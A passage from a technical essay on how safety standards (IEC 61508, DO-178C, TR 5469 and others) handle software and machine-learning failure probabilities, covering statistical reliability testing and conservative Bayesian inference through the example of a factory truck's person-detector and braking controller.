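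All of this relies on judgement rather than failure data. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 divides the permitted failure probability by ten and raises the suggested rigour from R1 to R2, but no measurement links the added rigour to the tenfold reduction. The annex is only informative, and the 61508 Association describes its scale as simple and informal. The association is more cautious at higher SILs. An earlier version of the guide left out SIL 3. The current version covers it on certain conditions, including that developers should, wherever possible, add an argument from experience of the software in use, and it still does not fully cover SIL 4. The UK's Health and Safety Executive took part in the meetings behind the guide, but its inspectors may still decide that such an assessment is not sufficient evidence of safety.

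The work results in a grade called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade applies to one element, such as the controller's software, whereas a SIL applies to a whole safety function, from camera to brake. Systematic capability expresses how confident people may be that design mistakes in the element will not keep the function from reaching its SIL. If the developers meet all the requirements for SIL 3, the software gets SC 3, and a designer may use it in a SIL 3 function. The standard then treats the software's part of the target as met. An element can also earn the grade through a record of successful use or a later assessment of existing software.

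Suppliers often speak of "SIL 3 software", which sounds like a claim about a failure rate. IEC evidently saw the confusion, because it lists a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the main changes in the third edition of the standard. According to a note in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard can be applied to part of a safety function, but applying it this way does not give that part a final SIL.

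### Aviation's levels without a failure rate

Under DO-178C, a program gets one of five levels based on the worst outcome its failure could contribute to, from A (such as loss of the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself. If the truck's controller brakes when "the gap is too short and the truck is moving", level A testers would have to show that each of those two conditions can switch the brake command by itself.

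DO-178C resembles IEC 61508-3 in these respects, but its levels do not come with bands of probabilities as SILs do. According to the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Engineers therefore cannot enter a level in the aircraft's safety assessment as if it were a hardware failure rate. The committee also left out guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the structure of the code or how quickly testers find defects, explaining that the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

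The aircraft as a whole still has numerical targets. For a large airliner, a failure condition that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate the hardware's contribution to this rate, but they assign the software a level instead of a failure rate, so it adds nothing to the calculated total. DO-178C does not state that the software's contribution is small, but whoever approves the aircraft has to believe that it is.

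### What the assumption amounts to

For a function with both hardware and software, the sum that matters is roughly

probability of dangerous failure ≈ hardware contribution + systematic contribution

Engineers calculate the hardware contribution and compare it with the target. They leave out the systematic contribution because they assume that strict development has made it too small to change the result. This assumption can hold even if the program contains faults, provided that the residual probability in the system's operating environment is small compared with the margin that the hardware leaves under the target.

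The failure probability left for software can be much smaller than the target for the whole function. The stopping function in the fenced aisle may fail on at most 5×10⁻⁴ of demands. With an inspection every six months, the brake alone accounts for 4.4×10⁻⁴. That leaves 6×10⁻⁵, or about one demand in 17,000, for the camera, the electronics and every mistake in the software. This figure is in the SIL 4 band, although the function is SIL 3. Anyone who develops the controller to SC 3 and leaves its software out of the sum is therefore assuming that SC 3 software fails less often than a SIL 3 function is allowed to.

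Strict development may well make the remaining probability of a dangerous fault negligible in a short program with one distance rule. This is less obvious for a large program. The margin for software failures also depends on the quality of the hardware. A worse brake reduces it, but the rules for developing the software stay the same, and none of the paperwork contains the figure of one in 17,000.

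### The objection that software inherits a target

Ladkin and Littlewood object that IEC 61508 gives software a reliability requirement but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. They argue from the standard's definitions, in which safety integrity is the probability that a system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily, and software safety integrity is the part of this that concerns dangerous systematic failures due to software. Software safety integrity is therefore a probability. A safety function can't meet its target if the software alone causes more dangerous failures than the target allows, so the target implies a requirement on the software whether or not anyone writes it down.

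The requirement may also cover more code than the developers expect. If they can't show that the stopping code is separate from the code that reads pallet labels, the label reader has the same SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate their software's reliability to an assessor, but they know of very few cases in which developers did so adequately. They add that knowledge of a program's internal workings is rarely, if ever, enough to establish the required integrity, and strict development mostly produces knowledge of that kind.

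Daniels and Tudor reply that there is usually no valid number to demonstrate. The usual statistics assume that a program has the same probability of success each time it runs, and Daniels and Tudor give several examples in which it does not. One program has a 16-bit counter that overflows, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. They also point out that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that any copy will run for two hours. An assessor who demanded a figure in such cases would get a misleading one.

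This is a serious warning about how people calculate the number, and Ladkin and Littlewood would accept much of it. They too have heard of many developers who just want to "put in the numbers" from operating experience and read off a SIL, and they say this generally won't work. But the reply does not remove the inherited requirement. A truck with the faulty counter will fail to brake at some point, and without knowing how often such failures happen, nobody can tell whether they are rare enough to leave out of the sum.

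Daniels and Tudor have other grounds for confidence, mainly nearly 30 years of airline service with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessor. This is also an argument from observed failures, but it applies to a development process rather than a single program. They also concede that a constant probability of success may be a fair assumption for a simple software interlock with no memory of earlier inputs. The truck's distance rule is close to this kind of interlock.

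Ladkin and Littlewood acknowledge that statistical testing alone faces significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards, so their objection makes a demand that is hardest to meet where a failure would do the most harm. Littlewood already knew of this difficulty in 1993, when he and Strigini considered accepting software on grounds other than measured reliability, as aviation does, and judged that this fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor quote that paper but answer that methods have improved since then, above all because modern processors make automated proof practical.

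Daniels and Tudor report that EASA told a meeting that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls. They find the basis for this position weak, because it was a 2014 draft that EASA never formally issued and that relied on a position paper that has since been withdrawn. The position still shows that EASA was unwilling to treat the remaining probability as negligible for an error this serious.

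### A residual that the developers have already measured

The residual probability for a hand-written controller is unknown, and an assessor can reasonably believe that it is tiny. The person-detector's developers, however, measured its errors before installing it. Its miss rate on the test images was 2×10⁻³, about 33 times what remains of the target after subtracting the brake's contribution.

The camera takes many pictures as the truck approaches, so the truck may still stop if the detector misses a person in one of them. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person three times in a row would be 2×10⁻³ cubed, or 8×10⁻⁹, which would be negligible. But a mechanic lying on the floor looks much the same in all three pictures, so a detector that misses him once is likely to miss him again. The chance of three misses in a row could therefore be anywhere between 8×10⁻⁹ and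 2×10⁻³, depending on how misses cluster in the factory. Rules about reviews, traceability and independent assessors can improve the detector, but following them does not show how its misses cluster.

Strict development of a learned component therefore has to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data, and also deal with errors that will remain even if nobody makes a mistake. Standards bodies have approached these remaining errors in several ways.

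### The 2010 edition and the classes of TR 5469

The current edition of IEC 61508 mostly excludes AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. The standard's actual entry is narrower. It concerns AI for fault correction, meaning software that works out how to recover when something has gone wrong. IEC published it in 2010, before neural networks became good at finding people in pictures. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to record their reasons. The advice leaves the technique out of the set of methods that earn a high systematic capability, and attaches no number to it.

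ISO and IEC took a more detailed approach in their technical report TR 5469 of January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways, one of which is the usage level, which describes what the AI does. The examples in the table are for the truck.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
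|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The person-detector that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network that looks for signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that derives the braking rule |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool that proposes tests for a warning display |
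| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the truck meets people |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | A label reader that is securely separated from the brakes |

The technology class describes how far existing methods suffice. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. They cannot fully do this for class II technology, but they can identify further methods that together give the necessary risk reduction. No such methods are known for class III technology. One component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that carry out the detector's multiplications can be class I, because a reviewer can check them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

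For class I, developers follow the existing standards. For class II, they compile appropriate additional requirements, which vary by usage level. For class III, TR 5469 describes no way to achieve an acceptable system except at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect safety. Level D is also the only level at which a network may keep learning in service.

Whether a system is class II or class III depends on its operating conditions as well as the network. A detector for a well-lit aisle with a flat floor might count as class II if its developers can list every condition that matters and test for each. The same network in an outdoor yard, with rain, low sun and unfamiliar clothing, might be class III. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about a case in between, because no measured quantity separates the classes.

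TR 5469 departs from the pure form of the view by using numerical failure rates. It describes how developers who cannot prove that a core function is correct would derive an acceptable failure rate for it from the target for the whole system, then choose the size of the test set to suit that rate and the confidence they want. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this testing gives a statistical confidence interval for the error rate rather than a hard upper limit, and the interval is valid only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system will meet in service.

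TR 5469 suggests including rare but dangerous events in the input data more often than they occur in real use, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but developers who use such a test to estimate the probability of failure have to weight each kind of image by its real frequency. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains only guidance, not requirements.

### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

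Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 assumes a structure for AI that only some systems have. Under this assumption, an AI component consists of a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and produces something like a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software with no safety role of its own, so engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508, and only the model needs new methods.

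Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. After an airliner lost all its normal flight controls in 1989, NASA built a system that let pilots fly an MD-11 by engine thrust alone. A neural network turned inputs from the pilots' usual controls into thrust commands. The network had learned beforehand and kept adapting in flight. In the early 2000s NASA tried a similar idea on a modified F-15 fighter, meant to let a pilot fly normally after damage to some control surfaces. The network is the controller in such systems, so a wrong command goes straight to the engines or control surfaces. Ladkin finds it implausible that engineers could treat the network as ordinary software under IEC 61508, and concludes that publishing TR 5469 does not address the safety of adaptive controllers.

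The criticism is convincing for these aircraft, though one step is weaker than the rest. Ladkin argues that the algorithm in TR 5469 is irreconcilably different from a flight controller because it outputs a prediction rather than commands, but also notes that the original text gives a prediction only as an example. The better argument is that the network itself has the safety role. TR 5469's table also supports Ladkin's conclusion, because it allows learning in service only at usage level D and so does not accommodate a controller that adapts in flight.

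Most of Ladkin's objection does not apply to the truck, because an engineer can check its learned detector and its hand-written controller separately. The objection would apply if the manufacturer replaced both with one network that went directly from camera image to brake command.

Ladkin suggests other properties for an assessor to examine. A model is accurate if its answers agree with the real world, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. For an adaptive controller, Ladkin would want accuracy on every input within its operating range. That is a demanding condition, and Ladkin leaves open how to express it as a risk, so this proposal does not provide a number either.

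### TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The specification matters because the new edition of IEC 61508 refers developers to it. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing.

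IEC circulated drafts of the third edition in February 2025 and registered the final text of the software part in June 2026, ahead of the November vote. The draft definitions introduced "software technology classes" as the standard's term for AI. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software by itself, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The sentence setting out this rule does not mention class III. The draft of Part 3 included all three classes in its scope, so the two drafts were inconsistent. IEC describes the final Part 1 more briefly, as clarifying its scope on AI and referring to external guidance.

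The maker of the person-detector therefore gains a route that the 2010 edition lacked, but most of it is set out in another document, TS 22440. Until ISO and IEC publish all of that document, the maker cannot know exactly what requirements a class II component must meet, or whether they will include a failure rate. For software in general, the third edition's draft Part 3 still grades techniques against the required systematic capability, as the 2010 edition does in effect, and sets no failure rate for a program.

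Several of the other changes would be useful for a learned component, even though IEC did not write them for AI. IEC lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. A developer who does this after retraining can catch cases where the new detector misses people the old one found. Developers also analyse how software might fail when they design the architecture, while adding a second sensor is still cheap, instead of during the final assessment. Requirements for reusing existing software now extend to SC 3 and SC 4, and IEC has revised the annex on software proven in use.

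A note in the draft of Part 1 could also mislead buyers. It allows a SIL to be applied to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could then truthfully claim SIL 3 for a neural network processor, although the claim would cover only hardware faults, such as broken circuits, and not the network's errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian.

### Cars, aircraft and factory machinery

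In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. It builds on the two existing car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage the data throughout the component's life, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The document sets no single failure rate for all components, so developers choose and defend their own measurable targets.

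In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have worked since 2019 on a joint document for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It is a process standard modelled on DO-178C, aviation's existing software standard, with objectives for the data and training as well as the code. Its assurance levels grade the rigour of the process and do not represent failure rates.

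EASA developed a related idea, learning assurance, in guidance that it last expanded in 2024. This means planned and systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. EASA also asks applicants for quantifiable guarantees of how well the network generalises. The theoretical limits on generalisation error are typically too loose for large networks, so an applicant with a large image-recognition network may have to rely on test results.

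The most important text for the factory truck is the EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but an independent body has to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" before they can be sold. It is debatable whether this rule covers the truck's detector, because the detector learned its behaviour but no longer changes once the truck is in service. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. It sets no permitted failure rate for a learned component, so the independent body has to decide how much evidence about how often the detector misses mechanics is enough.

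## The view that the probability can be measured by testing and operation

The independent body could also have testers run the finished system on a large number of realistic demands, check every result, and calculate from the number of failures how high the failure probability could still be. The testers don't need to know whether the system contains faults or what they are. The method works for a trained network as well as for hand-written code, provided the testers have realistic inputs and a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

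*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows with a small example that even a rough number is useful. Suppose a machine becomes dangerous if a hardware part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The hardware part fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup with a probability of 10⁻². Engineers often enter an implausibly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, and conclude that they should improve the hardware part. But if the best figure they can justify for the program is 10⁻², the program and its backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the hardware part.

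### The 3/p rule

Suppose that the truck's stopping software has a probability p of failing on any one demand, and that the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. The chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − p, so the chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program with a high p is unlikely to get through a long test. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers make n so large that a program as bad as p would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

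(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so

n ≈ 3/p

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If a function runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), and the same steps give t ≈ 3/λ at 95 percent confidence.

In the fenced aisle, the brake's share of the target leaves a failure probability of 6×10⁻⁵ for everything else. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software fails less often than that, testers need 50,000 stops without a failure. A person strays into the aisle once in five years, so one truck would take 250,000 years to make that many stops. But testers can stage them by pushing a dummy in front of the truck. If they do this once a minute, day and night, they finish in about five weeks.

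A program that only just meets the target, with a true failure probability of 6×10⁻⁵, has only a 5 percent chance of getting through the 50,000 stops. Even a program ten times better fails the test about one time in four. Testers can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but then they need about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that this p is constant over the product's service life. It therefore differs from the average that engineers calculate for the brake.

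### The figures in IEC 61508-7

Annex D of Part 7 of IEC 61508, which is guidance rather than a requirement, applies this rule to existing software with a record of operation. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the annex's table, which uses the lowest failure rate in each SIL band. For SIL 3, that is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest rate in the band, which is 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and requires only a tenth as much evidence. The table in this section compares the two at 95 percent confidence.

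| SIL | Failure-free demands, strict edge (Annex D) | Failure-free hours, strict edge (Annex D) | The same hours in years, for one unit | Failure-free demands, loose edge | Failure-free hours, loose edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 3×10⁹ | 340,000 | 30,000 | 3×10⁸ |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3×10⁸ | 34,000 | 3,000 | 3×10⁷ |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3×10⁷ | 3,400 | 300 | 3×10⁶ |
| 1 | 300 | 3×10⁶ | 340 | 30 | 3×10⁵ |

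For 99 percent confidence, every entry rises by about half. (The annex's table, as Daniels and Tudor print it, has 4.6×10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99 percent. This must be a misprint for 4.6×10⁶, because 95 percent confidence already takes 3×10⁶.)

The choice of which edge of the SIL band to use can decide whether a supplier's evidence is sufficient. A supplier with 3×10⁷ failure-free hours has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is all that SIL 3 means. An assessor who follows Annex D will ask for ten times as many hours, enough to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 4.

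One truck needs about 34,000 years to accumulate 3×10⁸ hours, but a fleet of 10,000 trucks needs only 3.4 years. During that time the manufacturer can't change the software, and no truck may fail dangerously. Few developers of continuous functions use the method at high SILs because it requires so many hours of operation. Daniels and Tudor write that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, where it takes longest, even though, according to Part 7 of the standard, very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

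### Where measurement stops being possible

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing the strictest aviation targets would require. They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

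Testers also remove faults as they find them, so perhaps they could extrapolate from the improvement. A reliability growth model does this by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and using it to estimate the rate after the latest correction. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after one correction and 0.00077 after six. On the fitted curve, each further correction divides the probability by about four.

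At ten inputs a second, the aviation target is 2.78×10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the curve reaches it after 23 corrections. The last fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers running the software at normal speed would wait 340,000 years to find it. For the six programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures depend on the curve continuing perfectly far beyond the data.

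*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in records from a command and control system. At its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. At the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less.

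They also asked what follows from a test with no failures at all. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours of testing without failing. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million more must more or less believe before testing that the program will run that long.

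Littlewood and Strigini do not think such targets are absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the probability of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, which is a reasonable requirement for one of many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show beforehand that a complex program meets the target, even if it does.

How much evidence testers can collect depends heavily on the system. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives only one input a month, and each input can be checked in a tenth of a second, testers can demonstrate the aviation target in 16 days. They leave such systems aside because these are usually not real-time systems. But a protection function that acts once in five years is this kind of system, if testers can run its software without waiting for a real truck.

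Ashmore reports tests of a control algorithm already in service, which ran at 320 cases per second on each processor core, with most of the time spent checking the answers. At that speed, a 32-core computer can test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags within a day. If the truck's braking rule takes distance, speed and load as 8-bit numbers, its developers can test every possible input. They then don't need to estimate a failure probability for the rule, provided that the requirement is right and the test computer behaves like the truck's. Ashmore is less hopeful about continuous functions, where showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 99 percent confidence would take about 4.6 million hours.

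The best-known practical case is the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that the software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system also protected the reactor. Regulators accepted that figure based on the quality of the development and analysis. Testers ran the software on a large, realistic sample of demands only after licensing, and the results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. To support that figure with 99 percent confidence, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough.

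Other writers have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never set one, and that applying one limit to every system would be absurd. Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests, so in some cases the main doubt is whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the test oracle, the program that judges the answers, is correct.

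### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone can't show that the software meets the target, an assessor may also want to count the strict development process as evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The assessor states how likely each possible failure probability seemed before the test (the prior), then uses Bayes' theorem to update these beliefs with the test results. But hardly anyone can honestly say how likely every value between 0 and 1 is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then finds the worst result consistent with them.

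Bishop and colleagues begin with an expert who is 99 percent sure that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and who will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ if the expert is right, and the program always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This figure is a thousand times worse than the one claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Some engineers had reasoned that if they were very confident in 10⁻⁵, they could safely treat a weaker figure such as 10⁻³ as certain. On this calculation they can't, at least until they have tested the program.

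Even a short test helps a lot, because a program that always fails will fail on the first demand. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the braking software is free of faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it does have faults. The truck then handles n demands without a failure. How likely is it to handle the next n without one?

1. If the software is fault-free, it survives both runs for certain.
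2. If it is faulty and fails with probability x, it survives the first n demands with probability s = (1 − x)ⁿ, and all 2n with probability s².
3. The overall chance of surviving the first run is 0.9 + 0.1s, and of surviving both runs 0.9 + 0.1s². Given that it survived the first, the chance of surviving the second is therefore (0.9 + 0.1s²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1s).
4. The assessor does not know s, so they look for the value that makes this fraction smallest.

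If s is 0.9, a faulty program fails so rarely that it would probably survive again, and the fraction is 99.1 percent. If s is 0.1, a faulty program would probably have failed in the first run, so survival suggests that the program is not faulty, and the fraction is 99.0 percent. The fraction is lowest when s² + 18s − 9 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.487 and a fraction of 97.4 percent. So with the assessor's 10 percent doubt, the software has at least a 97.4 percent chance of handling the next n demands, whatever the value of s.

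An assessor who starts from a uniform prior, in which all failure probabilities are equally likely, gets (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), or barely more than 50 percent, from the same test. Nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from the belief that the software may be perfect.

The answer agrees with the general solution that Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. When there have been no failures, the worst-case chance is (1 − y)ᵐ(m + k)/k, where k is the number of past demands, m is the number of future demands, and y is the least favourable failure probability. When m and k are equal, this is 2s, or 0.974.

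When the past and future runs are equally long, the result simplifies to 2√q ÷ (1 + √q), where q is the prior confidence that the software is fault-free. A q of 50 percent gives 83 percent, and a q of 10 percent gives 48 percent, slightly less than the uniform prior gives. If the future run is ten times as long as the past run, 90 percent prior confidence gives at least 92.7 percent, while the uniform prior gives about 9 percent.

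The same method can also provide a figure for the truck's safety calculation. With 90 percent prior confidence, the worst-case probability of failing the next demand after n successes is about 0.039/n. Getting this below 6×10⁻⁵ takes about 660 stops, or 11 hours with the dummy. A uniform prior would require nearly 17,000 stops. Both counts are based on average probabilities that already include the assessor's doubt, so they are not directly comparable with the 50,000 stops for 95 percent confidence.

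A single failure proves that the software is not fault-free. An assessor whose only stated belief was that it might be fault-free is left with a worst-case chance of zero, however many demands the software handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor then also needs to state beliefs about how bad a faulty program is likely to be.

In one example, the assessor wants a 99 percent chance that the system will handle 46 further demands. With a uniform prior, the system must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst within each range, the totals rise to 46,861 and 52,320. The uniform prior may look neutral, but in this example it is far more optimistic than the worst case consistent with those three probabilities.

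Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about corrected software. After a correction, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the correction changed nothing than to treat the program as new and restart the count from zero. In this example, if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, testers who keep it in the record need another 8,229 demands, compared with 4,602 if they restart the count.

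### What would justify the 90 percent

The example depends entirely on the assessor's prior confidence, so that confidence needs a basis. For a very small program, the basis can be a test of every input or a mathematical proof. Either could justify confidence well over 90 percent in the truck's braking rule. Doubt would remain about the requirement and the surroundings, because a proof applies only to a formal description of the truck.

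The development process is another possible source of evidence. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that reviews, proofs and strict coding rules aim to remove every fault. Evidence that developers followed them therefore suggests that the program may be perfect, rather than that its probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴ or any other specific figure. Conservative Bayesian inference suits strict development because it converts confidence in perfection into an upper bound on the probability of failure.

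It is much harder to say how much confidence a process deserves. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a process has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If success means a fault-free program, eight successes in a row give a 90 percent chance that the next program is fault-free. But the eight must be similar to the new program and must be known to be fault-free, which takes long service or exhaustive checking. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects even basic data, such as how often a property that developers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such data, an assessor who writes down 90 percent is mostly guessing, and the worst-case calculation does not allow for that guess being wrong.

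The argument does not apply to the truck's person-detector, because its developers know that it misses people and so have zero confidence that it is free of errors. They can still hold beliefs about how often it fails, but they do not have the belief that reduced the testing to 660 stops.

### The conditions for a valid measurement

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading about when its numbers apply. In their account, an assessor must establish the following before using the 3/p rule:

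- The program is deterministic, and its output depends only on the current input, not on anything left over from earlier ones.
- Its probability of failure stays constant, and successive demands are independent.
- It starts each run in a known initial state, or the assessor can recognise every run that did not start that way and leave it out.
- Somebody detects and records every failure, including any that another failure hides.
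- The inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the record.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result.

Hardly any control program ignores earlier inputs. The truck's controller may compare several distance readings to calculate how fast the truck is approaching a person. Ladkin and Littlewood answer that such a program can be "effectively stateless". If it clears its memory after each stop, the assessor can count the whole sequence of readings during one approach as a single input. The protection systems of some nuclear plants work this way, returning to their initial state after each use.

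Their example of hidden surroundings is a program whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

Proponents of this view insist that the distribution of inputs at a new site must be exactly the same as in the recorded operation. Some programs stop performing their critical function when a special combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. The maker's records leave out these sessions because they are not normal use. If a new site occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs differ in only one point.

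Requiring the tests to match the new site exactly would rule out almost any claim, because no two factories are identical, but a weaker condition still gives a useful bound. If at most a fraction ε of the demands at the new site are of a kind missing from the tests, the failure probability there can exceed the tested one by at most ε. To support a target failure probability, ε must be at least as small as the target. If one stop in 1,000 involves a situation that the tests left out, testing alone cannot support a failure probability below about 10⁻³, however many tests are run.

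Ladkin and Littlewood give the fullest consideration to a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. This is more than enough for the highest failure rate that SIL 3 allows, but too little for Annex D. They reject the claim for other reasons. An operating system keeps a great deal in memory, so one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and the whole sequence of what it receives in that time counts as one input. Such a sequence almost certainly never occurs twice, and nobody can show that the new use will produce the same sequences as the old. The Linux kernel also doesn't start from a fixed state, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers.

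Annex D nevertheless calls its approach particularly appropriate for operating systems, compilers and other system software. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2015) says that this sentence clearly illustrates why the annex needs revising. According to IEC (2026), the third edition's revised annex has new wording, explanations and examples.

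### The objections of Daniels and Tudor

Daniels and Tudor accept most of these conditions but think that real software seldom meets them. Their program with the 16-bit counter, for example, fails after 65,535 successes. A tester who applied the 3/p rule to those successes would claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the program fails less than once in about 22,000 demands, even though it is certain to fail on the next one.

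Ladkin and Littlewood had in effect dealt with this case seven years earlier. The counter keeps its value from one demand to the next, so the demands are not independent and the tester should not have applied the rule. If the program resets the counter before each demand, the counter never overflows. Otherwise, each test has to run from start-up to shutdown, and the 65,535 successes since start-up are only part of one test. This answer holds only if the assessor knows that the counter exists.

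The leap-year program, which runs correctly for four years (35,040 hours) before it meets a 29 February, is harder to deal with. Daniels and Tudor say its users would have had a high degree of confidence that it was correct, but the statistics do not support that much confidence. By the 3/p rule, 35,040 hours without a failure are evidence only that the program fails less often than about once in 11,700 hours, which is not good enough even for SIL 1. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an even chance of another four years without a failure.

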